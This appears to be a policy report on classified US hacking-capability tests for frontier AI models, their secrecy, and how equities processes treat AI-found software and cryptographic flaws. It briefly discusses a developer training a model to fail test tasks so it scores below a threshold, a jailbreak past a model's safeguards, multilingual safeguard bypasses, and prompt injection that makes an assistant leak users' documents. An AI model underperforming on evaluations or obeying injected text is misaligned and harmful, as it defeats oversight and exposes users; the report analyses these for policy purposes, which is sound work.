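Secret results become a problem when officials and politicians use them to argue for public policy. Senator Mark Warner supported his call for compulsory testing of every frontier model with a result that the affected companies could not examine. He has also complained about secrecy himself. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from his office, reports that in August he and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging the risk a model poses to national security.

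The NSA could release more without helping an attacker. The auditors in 2018 reported the size of the team and the time it took, but did not name the weapon. Once the owners of the classified systems have fixed the flaws, the NSA could publish which version of Mythos it tested, what access the model started with, and how many systems the model tried to enter and how many it entered. Those details would settle most of the disagreement between Warner and the official.

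## The classified American test for frontier models

On 2 June 2026, nine days before Senator Warner described the Mythos test, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to make classified testing of AI models routine. Most of the order is about strengthening network defences, but section 3 directs three departments to build a classified test of how well models can hack. It also directs them to work with AI developers to design a way for the government to see the most capable models early. The administration has since worked out the details but has made almost none of them public.

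### What section 3 provides

The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified test, and design the framework for developers | The Treasury; the NSA's director, for the Defense Department; CISA's director, for Homeland Security | The National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; the president's science adviser; NIST's director, for the Commerce Department |
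| Make the "determination" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director; the science adviser; CISA's director; others in the Defense Department |

NIST, the parent of the civilian testing body CAISI, only advises on the first task and isn't mentioned in the second. This was a setback for the Commerce Department, which had been arguing with the spy agencies for weeks over who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a May *Washington Post* report on the dispute. Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said the same month that it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. That is a good argument for giving the NSA these tools, but it doesn't show that the agency should also evaluate models.

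The word "determination" is ambiguous. Section 3 requires the departments to build the test and "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. The order doesn't name the official who decides whether a particular model has reached it, and a later clause leaves that decision to "the Federal Government".

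Many commentators think the director also judges each model. The think tank IAPS reads the order this way, as do Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* and Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. That may well be what happens in practice, because the NSA has the staff and secure computers to run the test. But the literal reading would let somebody else apply the NSA's threshold, as some critics want.

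A developer that takes part gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, but Trump worried that this would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", as Just Security points out, although press reports have described them as a review before public release. If a company wants a group of banks to try its model from 1 October, the government could have it from the beginning of September. The public might get it a week after the banks, a year after, or never, because section 3 sets no date for general release.

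The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no selection criteria, so a hospital, for example, cannot tell whether it would qualify.

Section 3 also rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company cannot refuse the label of covered frontier model. He wrote that the NSA decides this "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (reported in Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models already on sale, which the agency can test like any other customer. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over, so a company that declines can probably avoid the label until release.

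### CAISI's parallel agreements

Companies were already giving the government early access by another route. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their frontier models before release, as reported in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI updated the agreements they had made under Biden, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI*. CAISI assesses what the five companies' models can do and researches ways to secure them. Officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, though their findings might affect how and when a company launched a model.

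The agreements overlap with the order. Google could give the same unreleased model to CAISI under its agreement and to the NSA under section 3. Section 3 doesn't require the two bodies to compare results, but a comparison would be useful because a large disagreement would suggest that one of the tests was faulty.

Outsiders could once have made part of this comparison themselves, because CAISI published some of its work, including reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that warned businesses about their security flaws. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the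 extent possible". CAISI did help write the October guidance on AI incidents, which gives advice rather than test results.

CAISI is also small, with a very limited budget, and may not have enough staff to test the necessary number of models within 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the policy researcher Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's test needs outside assessors, but doesn't suggest CAISI as one.

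### From the June directive to December

The departments had until 1 August to finish the test and the framework, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to limit its use for finding software flaws.

The directive came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, that company alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations, and no systematic test had found Fable more dangerous than other models. The directive covered only foreigners, but it effectively suspended Fable worldwide, presumably because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the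 US Government Should Answer* (2026).

This showed other developers what the government could do to them, although it was not an application of section 3, whose test did not yet exist. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and explained that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

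On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not publish it. Officials are supposed to classify information whose release would damage national security. Since they left the framework unclassified, security is probably not the main reason for withholding it.

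Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are outside the scheme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework expressly rules out restricting open models after release. On the day the White House told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted American open source to be "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) says this raises questions about how the administration will assess the risks of a technology it wants everyone to use.

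Restricting an open model after release does little, because nobody can recall the copies. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. When somebody finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can fix the model or withdraw it, but the developer of an open model can't do either to copies that others already hold.

Critics also complained that the exemption could help Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. A voluntary scheme run by the American government is unlikely to attract Chinese developers, so the exemption matters more for American open models.

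Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's Tim Kosiba said in late August that the agency wanted access to every model, but didn't say whether companies had begun to submit any under the order. Citing the *New York Times*, the article also reports that the NSA was already using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Section 3 allows for limits on how the government uses the models it receives. But as long as those limits are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a model against a foreign ministry if a company submitted it for testing.

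Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the framework under freedom of information law and received 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus saw the pages and wrote that the framework had been "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead AI policy as head of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Section 3 of the order had given the Director no role, so the appointment brought AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies than the order had.

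The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the British testers at AISI, who lost access to Mythos in June.

By early December there was still no sign of publication, and there doesn't seem to be any public list of covered frontier models. The administration's recent announcements had concerned a voluntary accord on safety controls that it had signed with large technology companies. On 3 December members of its AI task force met six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers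 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because these auditors are hired to monitor the companies' own models, they do not provide a check on the NSA's test.

The day before that meeting, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography. They concluded that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they didn't name the affected systems. Cryptographers could judge this for themselves because Anthropic had published its findings. They would have nothing to examine if the NSA announced a model was below its threshold.

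### Four things a tester can hide

The secrecy of an AI test can cover its items, its method, its threshold or its results. Hiding each protects something different.

A hypothetical version of the test has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60. (The real figures are secret.) Alder, a large developer, has a model that completes 64 tasks, and Birch, a much smaller company, has one that completes 56, so only Alder's model is covered.

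If Alder could read the **test items**, it might train its model to score lower, not higher as on most benchmarks, because a covered model faces a delay and a restricted first release. Alder could train the model to fail five of the tasks, score 59 and launch to everybody, although the model would be almost as good at hacking as before. Foreign attackers who obtained the items would also learn which flaws American testers look for, and could concentrate on others.

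Hiding the test items prevents both, and civilian testers do it too. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But hiding the items also means fewer people can find mistakes in the test. If a badly configured server exposes the answers to six tasks, Alder's true score is 58, and the government has delayed its launch unnecessarily.

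The **method** is how the testers run the items, including how many attempts the model gets, how much text it may process, which hacking tools it has and whether people help it. Some of this is rightly secret. If the NSA connects a model to tools it also uses against foreign networks, a full description of the method would expose those tools.

But a score means little to anyone who doesn't know the method. AISI expected Mythos Preview would have done better with a larger token budget. If the NSA gave Alder's model 100 million tokens and Birch's 10 million, Birch's model might score lower because of its smaller budget, and neither company would know. Testers also have to decide whether to remove a model's safeguards. With them in place, Alder's model might refuse most of the tasks and complete only ten. A test of Fable 5 with its safeguards working could have missed the danger that led to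 the June directive.

Hiding the **threshold** stops Alder from aiming for a score of 59. This adds little protection if the items are already secret, because Alder can't easily control its score on tasks it has never seen. It also makes planning difficult for Birch, which is training a larger model and doesn't know whether to prepare for a normal or restricted launch. Officials could also change a secret threshold without anyone noticing. If they lowered it to 55 because they disliked Birch, its current model would be covered, and outsiders couldn't tell this from an honest decision.

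The **results** include detailed records, scores and whether a model is covered. The records may describe unfixed flaws, which is a good reason to keep the records secret. Thieves might learn from a published score of 64 that Alder's model is worth stealing, although they could probably guess that from Alder's advertising.

Alder can't dispute its result without seeing it, but under the order the departments share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". If criminals later use Birch's model to attack hospitals, the public will also want to know whether the test missed the danger or officials ignored it. And it is hard to keep secret for long which models are covered. If Alder's model goes to a few banks first while Birch's goes on sale to everyone, most people in the industry will work out that only Alder's is covered.

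### The arguments over secrecy

The usual argument for classification is strongest for the test items and parts of the method. Even Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

A Semafor columnist offers a different defence. The columnist thinks it is unrealistic to expect any test to certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. This could help with both offensive hacking and cyber defence, so the government would want to keep it private anyway.

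That is probably a fair description of what the NSA gains, but given the agency's dual mission, it weakens the case for the test as a public safeguard. If Alder's model can break into a common type of firewall, the NSA may prefer to keep that secret. The order sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but section 3 does not require the testers to send it what they find.

The most direct objection to the secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the test. Hickok notes that the order provides for no unclassified summaries to Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office. Hickok also expected freedom of information requests to be useless, which was slightly too pessimistic, given the 132 pages. Still, outsiders are in roughly the same position as they were with Dual EC, when they could not confirm by studying the numbers behind it that those numbers had been chosen honestly.

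Mistakes are also more likely to be noticed when the test overrates a model than when it underrates one. Alder loses money if its model is overrated and will complain, even if it can't prove anything, but Birch has no reason to object if its model is underrated.

Critics also say the scheme favours large companies. The order calls for the framework to be designed "with AI developers" and, as Just Security points out, mentions no other group. The three developers who reviewed the draft were among the largest. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, but the government had published no criteria for getting it. A law firm had already advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to become trusted partners, which is easier for a bank with a Washington office than for a rural hospital.

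However, the test itself may burden large developers more than small ones. Semafor cites a Politico report that vetting would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. Birch could then launch while Alder waited. Large firms benefit mainly from helping to write the rules and from early access to each other's models.

The objection about disfavoured companies comes from how the government treated Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The export-control directive came four months later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were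 not seriously frightened by Fable and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Allies of the administration denied any connection.

The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. The Center for American Progress, which calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI also had to restrict a launch that month, which suggests officials were worried about hacking ability in general, though the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. A public threshold would not have prevented the June directive, since officials didn't use the NSA's test to justify it. But it would have let people ask whether Fable 5 exceeded the threshold and GPT-5.6 did not, which would have been a reason to treat the two companies differently.

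The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The second claim depends on the wider reading of "determination", but even on the literal reading, the agency helps build the test, sets the threshold and wants the models for its own work. It therefore has a reason to set the threshold low, since it may receive each extra covered model before anyone else. This incentive is somewhat limited because the scheme is voluntary, and developers may stop taking part if the threshold is low enough to cover ordinary models.

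### Proposed remedies

Liu's main proposal is to have someone other than the NSA run the test. The candidates are federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these centres as dependent on federal support but managed by contractors. They are meant to give agencies independent technical advice.

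The departments named in the order would still write the test. When Alder submitted a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a centre, which would run the tasks in an isolated environment and keep complete logs. The centre would then report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the results were inconclusive. The NSA's director would make the final decision after receiving the report.

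The government already buys cloud services in a similar way, with independent assessors examining a company's security and an agency official deciding whether to accept the risk. Liu estimates that the centres could run 15 to 30 evaluations a year for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. On these rough figures, each evaluation would cost $1 million to $5 million in the first year, including the cost of setting up the facilities.

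The centres would be independent of Alder and Birch, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work. Their independence from the government is more doubtful, since all four that Liu names have sponsors among the agencies responsible for the order. The memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". The centres' reports would also be classified, so the public would learn nothing new.

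The proposal would still improve on the present arrangement. If a centre found that Alder's model had not exceeded the threshold and the director designated it anyway, there would be a written record of the disagreement, and an inspector general or a congressional committee with clearance could ask why. Having a second group of specialists run the tasks would also make faulty ones easier to spot.

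The memo's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after a public consultation. An applicant would have to show that:

- it needs early access for a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure
- it can keep the model secure
- the public benefit would match its own commercial advantage
- it will log how it uses the model

Selection could not be based on a commercial relationship with the developer. Liu cites as a precedent CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose first members in 2021 were mostly large technology and security companies. The collaborative had no clear criteria for joining, and CISA's advisers later told the agency to clarify them.

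Published criteria would cost only about $2.5 million to draft and would reveal nothing about the test. But the requirement to keep the model secure could exclude the organisations that most need help. A rural hospital with one IT worker has weak defences, so it would benefit from a model that finds the flaws in them but would struggle to prove that it could keep that model secure. The hospital might do better with a supervised service, in which a trusted company runs the model for it.

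De Mooy concentrates on the threshold, which she would have the government publish while keeping its methods of assessment secret. American export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits such as key lengths for encryption. Publishing "60 out of 100" would be pointless while the tasks are secret, so the limit would have to be something a developer can recognise, such as a model's ability to take over a small company's network without human help.

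A threshold for the computing power used in training would be easier to apply, because Birch would know before training began whether its model would exceed it. An earlier federal threshold was 10^26 calculations, and the EU uses 10^25. But a company can stay just below the threshold, or cheaply train a finished model further to make it much better at hacking. De Mooy therefore recommends using computing power only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities.

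She also wants rules for what happens after the 30 days. The order doesn't specify when the period begins or whether officials can extend it. Under her proposal, the developer could release the model at the end of the period unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different authority. If testing is slow, a developer might then release a dangerous model, but that could happen under the present order too, because participation is voluntary. She also wants the government to publish each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, none of which would help an attacker.

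Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI at NIST, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), arguing that safety benchmarks themselves should be public and easy to interpret. Developers could train their models on the items in a public benchmark, so it wouldn't replace the classified test, but it would complement it. If Alder's model did far worse on a public set than on a secret set of similar difficulty, testers would have reason to suspect that Alder had trained it to fail the public tasks. The NSA could add old tasks to the public set once the flaws they rely on had been fixed.

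Trump could adopt all of these changes without Congress, and a later president could drop them just as easily. The Center for American Progress wants a law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Third Way argues for mandatory vetting, which would close a gap identified by the Congressional Research Service: a major developer can decline to join the voluntary scheme. Mandatory vetting would also make secrecy harder to justify. Under the present order, Birch can refuse a test it doesn't trust. If testing were compulsory, Birch would need to know the threshold, see its result and be able to appeal.

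## Deciding whether to disclose flaws that AI finds

An AI model that is good at hacking will eventually find flaws in software that millions of people use. Such a flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. When a government agency finds one, officials can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. The United States and Britain each have a procedure for deciding, called an equities process because every department argues for its own interest, or "equity", in the flaw. Both procedures were created before language models could find flaws, and AI changes the probabilities that the decision depends on.

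### How officials decide

The White House published the charter of the American process in November 2017, and GCHQ described the British one a year later.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as its secretariat | A panel of technical experts, then a GCHQ board, then a committee under the NCSC's head |
| Starting position | Disclosure usually serves the national interest | Disclose unless there is a good reason not to |
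| Criteria | Defence; intelligence, policing and military use; business; foreign relations | Whether a fix is possible; the need for intelligence; the risk to users |
| What is exempt | Some flaws covered by agreements with partners or linked to sensitive operations | Flaws that a partner has already reviewed; software its maker no longer supports; products that are insecure by design |
| Review of flaws kept | Yearly | At least yearly |

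Suppose an NSA team uses an AI model to find a flaw in a popular office router. The team reports it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. If other departments object, the board discusses the flaw and votes if it can't agree. Members ask how many people use the router, how likely a foreign service is to find the same flaw, and whether owners would install a fix. They weigh the answers against what the NSA could learn through the router. They also consider what would happen to the manufacturer and to relations with allies if the secret came out.

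The board has options between full disclosure and silence. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or tell people how to protect themselves without explaining what is wrong.

Some flaws never reach the board. If a company sells the NSA a hacking tool under a contract that forbids disclosure, the flaw that the tool exploits may be exempt from the board's review. The details of the exemptions are in a classified annex. Agencies must tell the board how many exempt flaws they hold, but they don't have to tell the public.

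In Britain, the hardest cases go to the NCSC's chief executive, who can refer exceptional ones to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary. Someone responsible for cyber defence therefore makes most of the difficult decisions, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Under a later law, the US government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot work out what share it discloses.

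### What EternalBlue cost

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret was in Windows' file-sharing software. The agency wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it and, according to former officials quoted in the *Washington Post*, used the tool for more than five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

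On 12 May criminals or spies released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The victims had two months to install Microsoft's fix before the attack, so the NSA's silence was only part of the cause. But if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in, say, 2013, far more computers would have had the fix by 2017. The case also shows that an agency's secret can get out without anybody rediscovering the flaw.

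### The odds of keeping a flaw secret

Rediscovery is the risk that AI changes most. If others find a share *r* of secret flaws each year, the chance that one particular flaw stays secret for *n* years is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

Two American studies from 2017 estimated *r*. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of about 200 zero-days and found that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that someone else independently found 15 to 20% of them each year.

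| Found by others each year | Still secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 60% (hypothetical, with AI) | 40% | 16% | 1% |

The RAND figure probably understates the danger, because a foreign service that finds a flaw doesn't announce it. The higher figures may overstate the risk for flaws an agency holds, since people who report flaws for a reward tend to look in the same places. The 60% is an assumption about a world in which many companies, criminals and governments run capable models over the same code, and nobody has measured it.

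A flaw has an even chance of lasting about 12 years at RAND's rate, but only about nine months at 60% a year. At the higher rate, an agency that keeps a flaw secret gets less intelligence from it, because the maker may soon find and fix it. Keeping it secret also puts the country's own hospitals at greater risk, because an attacker may find it first. An agency with a good model loses less by disclosing a flaw than it used to, because it can find a replacement sooner.

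This argument could be weakened by the fact that some flaws are harder to find than others. If AI made half of them easy to find, others might find 90% of those each year but only 5% of the rest. After two years, about 1% of the easy flaws would still be secret, compared with about 90% of the hard ones. An agency that had already kept a flaw secret for two years could then reasonably expect to keep it secret much longer, especially if it found the flaw with a model or method that nobody else has.

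Fixing one flaw also does little good if the software has many others, because attackers can use those instead. This is less of a problem if defenders are fixing flaws in bulk, as the makers of Linux were in 2026, but it matters for software that nobody maintains.

A fix can also help attackers, who can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. AI makes that comparison faster. A hospital that takes four months to install the fix may therefore be in more danger than before, while a bank that updates its computers overnight benefits from disclosure. But the hospital was already exposed to anyone who had secretly found the flaw, and without disclosure it would never get the fix. The argument for telling the maker is much stronger than it was in 2017 for software that is widely used and still maintained.

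### Project Glasswing

Most flaws that AI finds don't come before an equities board, because companies find them. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic had to decide for itself whom to tell about the flaws its Mythos Preview model found. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it tried, including several major encryption libraries. *Quantum Security & PQC* names two of them, OpenSSL and wolfSSL. The flaws in both were mistakes in the code, not in the underlying mathematics, so the maintainers could fix them with an ordinary update.

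When Anthropic announced the project in April, it described a few flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. They included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. The company said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and it withheld their details.

For some of those flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the report, like the hashes that developers publish for model files. Once the maker has issued a fix and Anthropic has released the report, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the company had the same report in April. Until then, an attacker can learn nothing useful from the hash. The agencies have rarely tried to make their secret claims checkable later.

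Under the arrangement, a private company still decided which organisations could search for flaws first. A large bank with access could repair its own software months before a competitor could look for flaws. If the NSA used its reported access to Mythos to find a new flaw in a commercial product, the charter would normally require it to submit the flaw for review. The position is less clear if Anthropic finds a flaw and tells the government before the maker has fixed it. The charter excludes flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly, so the NSA could learn of such a flaw from Anthropic without any board considering whether the agency may use it in the meantime.

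### The clearinghouse and patching priorities

Disclosure on this scale can leave maintainers with many duplicate or false reports to sort through. Suppose three companies use AI to search the same file-compression library, which two volunteers maintain. Each company reports 50 flaws, 40 that all three found and 10 that only it found. The volunteers get 150 reports about 70 different flaws, some of which may not be real.

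Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July 2026 to deal with this. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to join. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the searches for flaws, confirm which flaws are real, decide which matter most, and help distribute the fixes. For the compression library, it could merge the 150 reports into 70, test them, and tell the volunteers which five flaws to fix first.

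The Treasury has to consult the NSA, along with CISA and the National Cyber Director, but it doesn't need the NSA's agreement. The NSA's role here is smaller than in the equities process or the classified test of frontier models. The role may still be useful to the NSA's hackers, because the order doesn't specify which unfixed flaws the agency may see through the clearinghouse, or forbid it to exploit them before the makers have issued a fix. The order also doesn't require the NSA to contribute flaws that it has kept secret.

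The order also has the clearinghouse "deconflict" scanning, which ordinarily means keeping searchers from interfering with each other. An agency with influence over the schedule could in theory steer searchers away from software it was exploiting. Nothing in the order suggests that purpose, and it would be harder to do with the Treasury in charge. A rule barring the NSA from using anything it learns through the clearinghouse would remove the doubt and probably make companies more willing to join.

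A flaw remains dangerous until people install the fix. Section 2(c) of the order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks. CISA was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its directive BOD 26-04 concerns which fixes to install first.

An IT department that receives 800 fixes in a month can't test and install them all at once, so it has to choose which to do first. Since 2021 CISA has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, with a deadline by which federal departments must fix each one. Other organisations, such as hospitals, can follow CISA's priorities but don't have to. The catalogue works well when few flaws ever lead to an attack, but less well if a criminal with an AI model can write an exploit on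 the day a fix comes out, because departments that wait for evidence of an attack might be the ones attacked.

### Flaws in the models themselves

The equities processes were designed for flaws in ordinary software and hardware, and it is uncertain whether they apply to AI models. The American charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that somebody could exploit. This definition could cover AI models, but the charter excludes the misuse of a product's normal features and products that have no security features by design. GCHQ also exempts products that are insecure by design.

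In the earlier example, an NSA analyst finds a way to make a popular AI assistant reveal its users' documents. If the method is a sentence that the developer doesn't know about, it has the main features of a zero-day. But an official could argue that the assistant is only following text, as its makers built it to do. The official could add that the weakness isn't new, because such assistants are already known to be open to prompt injection. Under that reading, the analyst would not have to submit the sentence for review.

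The usual criteria also don't work well for AI models. A software maker can usually fix a flaw permanently, but the assistant's developer can't be sure that blocking the analyst's sentence or retraining the model will stop a reworded version from working. Disclosure can't fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but their owners could at least cut off the model's access to sensitive documents.

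Flaws in the software around a model are an easier case. If the analyst finds that a server connecting models to tools never checks who is making a request, that flaw is an ordinary programming mistake and belongs in the usual process.

Officials can also withhold findings about models without weighing their intelligence value. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence had about 40 researchers attack several AI systems for two days. They found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in languages such as Russian or Telugu. NIST never released the report. People familiar with the matter said this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Company representatives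 attended, so the makers of those systems could have learned about the flaws, but developers of other models with the same weaknesses had to find them again.

An AI company can't tell from the public rules whether the NSA would report a flaw in its model. The administration could settle this by adding one sentence to the charter, stating that it covers any undisclosed method of making an AI system act against its owner or user.

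### The encryption findings of July 2026

Flaws in encryption are harder to handle than flaws in a router's software. Programmers can fix their own mistakes with an update, but if the mathematics is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption.

One flaw was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK relies on a lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions. Experts had examined it for two years, but Mythos found a symmetry in the grid that lets an attacker skip much of the search for the secret key. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

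The other result concerned AES, the cipher that NIST chose in 2001 to succeed DES. Mythos sped up the best attack on a weakened version, which has seven rounds instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack would still require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK and AES attacks were "very different in quality". The HAWK attack is also easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Mythos discovered the AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. An official who receives an AI-made finding like the AES attack may have to decide whom to tell before anyone knows whether it is true.

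Disclosure was easy in both cases because neither attack endangered a system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the finding in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of the paper, and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list when it published the paper. In that post, it asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects, and said that academia, government and industry would have to work out the answer together.

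### The lattice papers of November

Anthropic's next findings were about lattices that people do rely on. It showed the findings privately to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and published four papers on 30 November. The main paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's new standards for agreeing on keys and for digital signatures.

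The attack is much slower than older attacks at the key sizes now in use. Its running time grows more slowly as keys get longer, so it eventually becomes faster, but only for far longer keys. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

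Outside cryptographers agreed with Anthropic that the result was no practical threat. Before the main paper came out, three who had read it told NPR this. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached the same conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, thought researchers might improve the attack but the gap between theory and practice would remain very large.

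The review group expected improvements on the result soon and asked NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which have less internal pattern for an attacker to exploit.

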